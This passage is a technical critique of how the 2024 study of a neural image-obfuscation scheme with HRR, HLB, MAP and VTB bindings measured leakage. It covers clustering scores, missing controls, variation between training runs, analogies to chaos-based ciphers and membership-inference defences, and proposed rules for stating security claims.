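Another possibility is that the new bindings leak on every dataset, and that clustering detects the leak only when the data is easy. The scores for MNIST encodings support this. With the new bindings, GMM did much better than k-means:

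| Binding | K-means on MNIST encodings | GMM on MNIST encodings |
|---|---|---|
| HRR | −0.02% | 0.01% |
| VTB | 0.00% | 4.67% |
| MAP | 0.17% | 3.39% |
| HLB | 0.09% | 2.53% |

The likely reason is that k-means compares averages, while GMM also accounts for how widely values vary. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in most images of a 1 and is black in most images of a 0. MAP-B turns it into 0.9 or −0.9 for the 1s and leaves it at 0 for the 0s. The average is zero in both cases, so k-means can't use this pixel to tell the digits apart, but GMM can because the values vary much more for the 1s. HRR mixes every pixel into every position, so the variation is the same across the whole encoding.

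Photos of cats have no such fixed outline, because a cat can be anywhere in the picture. Each pixel therefore varies similarly in every class, and GMM finds almost nothing. The binding treats photo and digit pixels the same way, so the low score on photos reflects a limit of the test.

The results may also depend on the training run. The U-Net is trained to maximize an adversary's error, which is largest when the adversary is confidently wrong. This does not require hiding the classes. If the U-Net makes the adversary classify every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, the adversary is always wrong, but the 3s and 7s remain in separate groups. The adversary then adapts and the U-Net changes again, so the amount of class information left in the outputs may depend on when training stops.

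Alam and colleagues do not report how much the leakage scores vary between runs. Their checklist cites two figures for error bars, but both show other experiments. Agreement among several clustering algorithms does not measure this variation if they all analyzed the outputs of the same trained network.

Variation in training cannot explain the scores for encodings, because the client makes an encoding before any network processes it. It also seems unlikely that all three new bindings had a bad run on MNIST by chance. But the HRR scores date from 2022 and the others from 2024, so a change in the code or training procedure could have affected all three new bindings. The comparison cannot separate the effect of such a change from that of the binding.

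### The missing control

A leakage score is hard to interpret without a control, which is the same algorithm's score on unprotected data. Other researchers have published suitable controls for MNIST. K-means scored 37% on the raw images in *Towards K-means-friendly Spaces* (2016) and 38%, averaged over ten runs, in *How to Achieve the Intended Aim of Deep Clustering Now* (2026). In the 2016 test, K-means put 53% of the images in the right cluster.

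| MNIST data | K-means score | Share of the raw-image score (37%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 37–38% | 100% |
| MAP outputs | 15.91% | 43% |
| HLB outputs | 13.67% | 37% |
| VTB outputs | 8.52% | 23% |
| HRR outputs | 1.28% | 3% |

Almost all of the agreement between clusters and digits disappears with HRR, but more than a third remains with HLB. GMM's score of 42.43% on MAP outputs is higher than the k-means score on raw digits, although a fair comparison would need GMM's score on raw digits.

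According to *Central Description Length (CDL) Clustering Validation Index* (2026), classical clustering methods find only weak structure in CIFAR-10 photos even when given the raw pixels, and their clusters agree poorly with the true classes. A score near zero on CIFAR-10 encodings may therefore be only slightly lower than the score on the photos themselves, in which case the encoding contributes little to the low score.

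Better methods find much more class structure. *Deep adaptive fuzzy clustering for evolutionary unsupervised representation learning* (2021), which trains a neural network to cluster images without labels, reports scores of 29% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on SVHN. In *How to Achieve the Intended Aim of Deep Clustering Now*, k-means itself reached 53% on a version of CIFAR-10 with 128 numbers per photo instead of 3,072. These figures show that the photos contain class structure that a stronger attacker could look for, but they cannot serve as controls for CSPS because the algorithms or the data differ.

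The best control for the outputs would be those of the same U-Net trained without a secret or an adversary. Alam and colleagues trained such a network in 2022 to measure the loss of accuracy. Clustering its outputs would have taken little extra work and shown how much class information the algorithms could find when nothing hid it.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A useful experiment would train each U-Net ten times from different starting weights, for every dataset and for both HRR and HLB, using the same code. After each run, the testers would cluster the outputs and also train a new attacker on labeled outputs. The possible causes predict different results:

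| Cause | Clustering of HLB's MNIST outputs | Trained attacker on HLB's outputs for other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST is unusual | High in every run | Close to guessing |
| HLB leaks everywhere, but clustering misses it | High in every run | Well above guessing |
| Training runs vary | High in some runs, near zero in others | Above guessing in some runs only |

There may be more than one cause. If HRR also scored high on MNIST with the current code, the difference between the bindings in the 2024 table would be due to the older code. The experiment needs 100 training runs, which is feasible for networks of this size.

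Ten runs without a leak would not rule out occasional failures, because the true share of leaky runs could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A client can reduce this risk by testing the particular network it plans to hand over.

### Misleading tests in other fields

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed many image ciphers that use formulas from chaos theory, and have often supported them with statistical tests of the encrypted images. *Depreciating Motivation and Empirical Security Analysis of Chaos-Based Image and Video Encryption* (Preishuber, Hütter and colleagues, 2018) presents deliberately insecure ciphers that do well on several of these tests. Passing the tests is necessary for a cipher to be secure, but not sufficient.

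One common test measures the share of pixels that encryption changes. Suppose a cipher XORs each pixel of a grayscale image with one byte of a repeating four-byte key. A pixel stays the same only if its key byte is zero, which has a 1 in 256 chance for a random key, so on average 99.6% of pixels change. But the key has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

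Such tests are still common. *Experimental Evaluation of Various Chaos-based Image Encryption Schemes* applied this test and others to five ciphers, using 26 color images, and concluded that all five had "strong cryptographic security".

Aerni and colleagues found comparable problems when they tested five heuristic defences for training data. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, seemed among the most private of the five when they averaged over the whole dataset. They then tested it on canaries, which are inputs chosen to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. Their attack detected 72.2% of the canaries at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the defence ranked second-worst.

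Another of the five, HAMP, randomizes how confident the model appears. The standard attack, which relies on that confidence, detected only 2.1% of training images at the same false-alarm rate. An attack that used only the predicted labels, which HAMP leaves unchanged, detected almost three times as many. Clustering by distance fails on CSPS encodings for a similar reason.

A proof can also give false confidence if readers apply it too broadly. A third defence, SELENA, comes with a proof that querying the model on one training image reveals nothing about whether that image was in the training data. The proof does not cover leaks through similar images. When Aerni and colleagues added near-duplicates of mislabeled canaries to the data, the detection rate rose from 13.8% to 52.7%.

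They also compared the defences with differentially private training that used so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless (ε was above 100 million). Even so, heuristic defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much on the canaries. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), which concerns obfuscation aimed at particular training examples, accepts these criticisms and recommends that tests focus on the most vulnerable data.

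### Rules for security claims

A security claim should state what the attacker knows and how many encodings the attacker receives. "Resists clustering without labels" is a much narrower claim than "secure". A test with one encoding per photo does not cover a client who sends ten encodings of the same photo to improve accuracy. This matters most for MAP-C, where repeated encodings reveal more of the photo.

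The main result should come from the dataset where the defense performs worst and the strongest adaptive attack. An attacker adapted to HLB would take absolute values before clustering or training a network, and one adapted to HRR would compute Fourier magnitudes. Papers should report the 18.44% figure for HLB outputs alongside any lower one, and should report that a trained attacker identified 81% of MNIST digits from HRR encodings. Researchers should exclude datasets they consider unsuitable before they see the results, because otherwise they can explain away any failure.

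Each leakage score needs a control on unprotected data, and preferably another on a scheme with a known leak. The claim should also give the range of scores over several training runs. Comparing the scheme with a simple alternative, such as adding noise to the photo until accuracy falls to the same level, would show whether the secret adds any protection.

Testers should report how exposed the most vulnerable inputs are. Aerni and colleagues needed results from 20,000 trained models to measure the risk to each training image separately, although canaries reduced the number to 64. Testing CSPS takes much less compute, because the network stays the same and only the secret changes. A tester can encode one photo 1,000 times and count how often the attacker correctly identifies its class.

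This could change how we should interpret the trained attacker's 43% accuracy on HRR encodings of CIFAR-10. If the attacker tends to give the same answer for every encoding of a photo, it may almost always be right about some photos and almost never about others. A client whose photo is in the first group would have little protection, regardless of the attacker's average accuracy.

A security claim should separate what researchers have proved from what they have measured. For HRR, the exposure of the Fourier magnitudes follows from the definition of binding, but the 43% accuracy was measured, and a better attacker may exceed it. Words such as "hides" and "protects" suggest a limit on every attacker, so it is clearer to report a measured result as what a particular attack recovered.

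### The 2024 claim in a supported form

The evidence in the 2024 paper supports a claim along these lines:

HLB is more accurate than HRR on all five datasets. Four clustering algorithms, given the number of classes but no labels, reached an ARI of at most 0.02% on HLB outputs for SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, compared with at most 0.21% for HRR. On MNIST, they reached 18.44% for HLB and 1.51% for HRR. These tests do not establish which binding is more secure. They lack matching scores for unprotected data, a measure of variation between training runs, and results for attackers trained on labeled HLB data.

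The HLB binding preserves pixel magnitudes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these magnitudes expose almost the whole photo, so HRR protects it better, even though HRR is less accurate.
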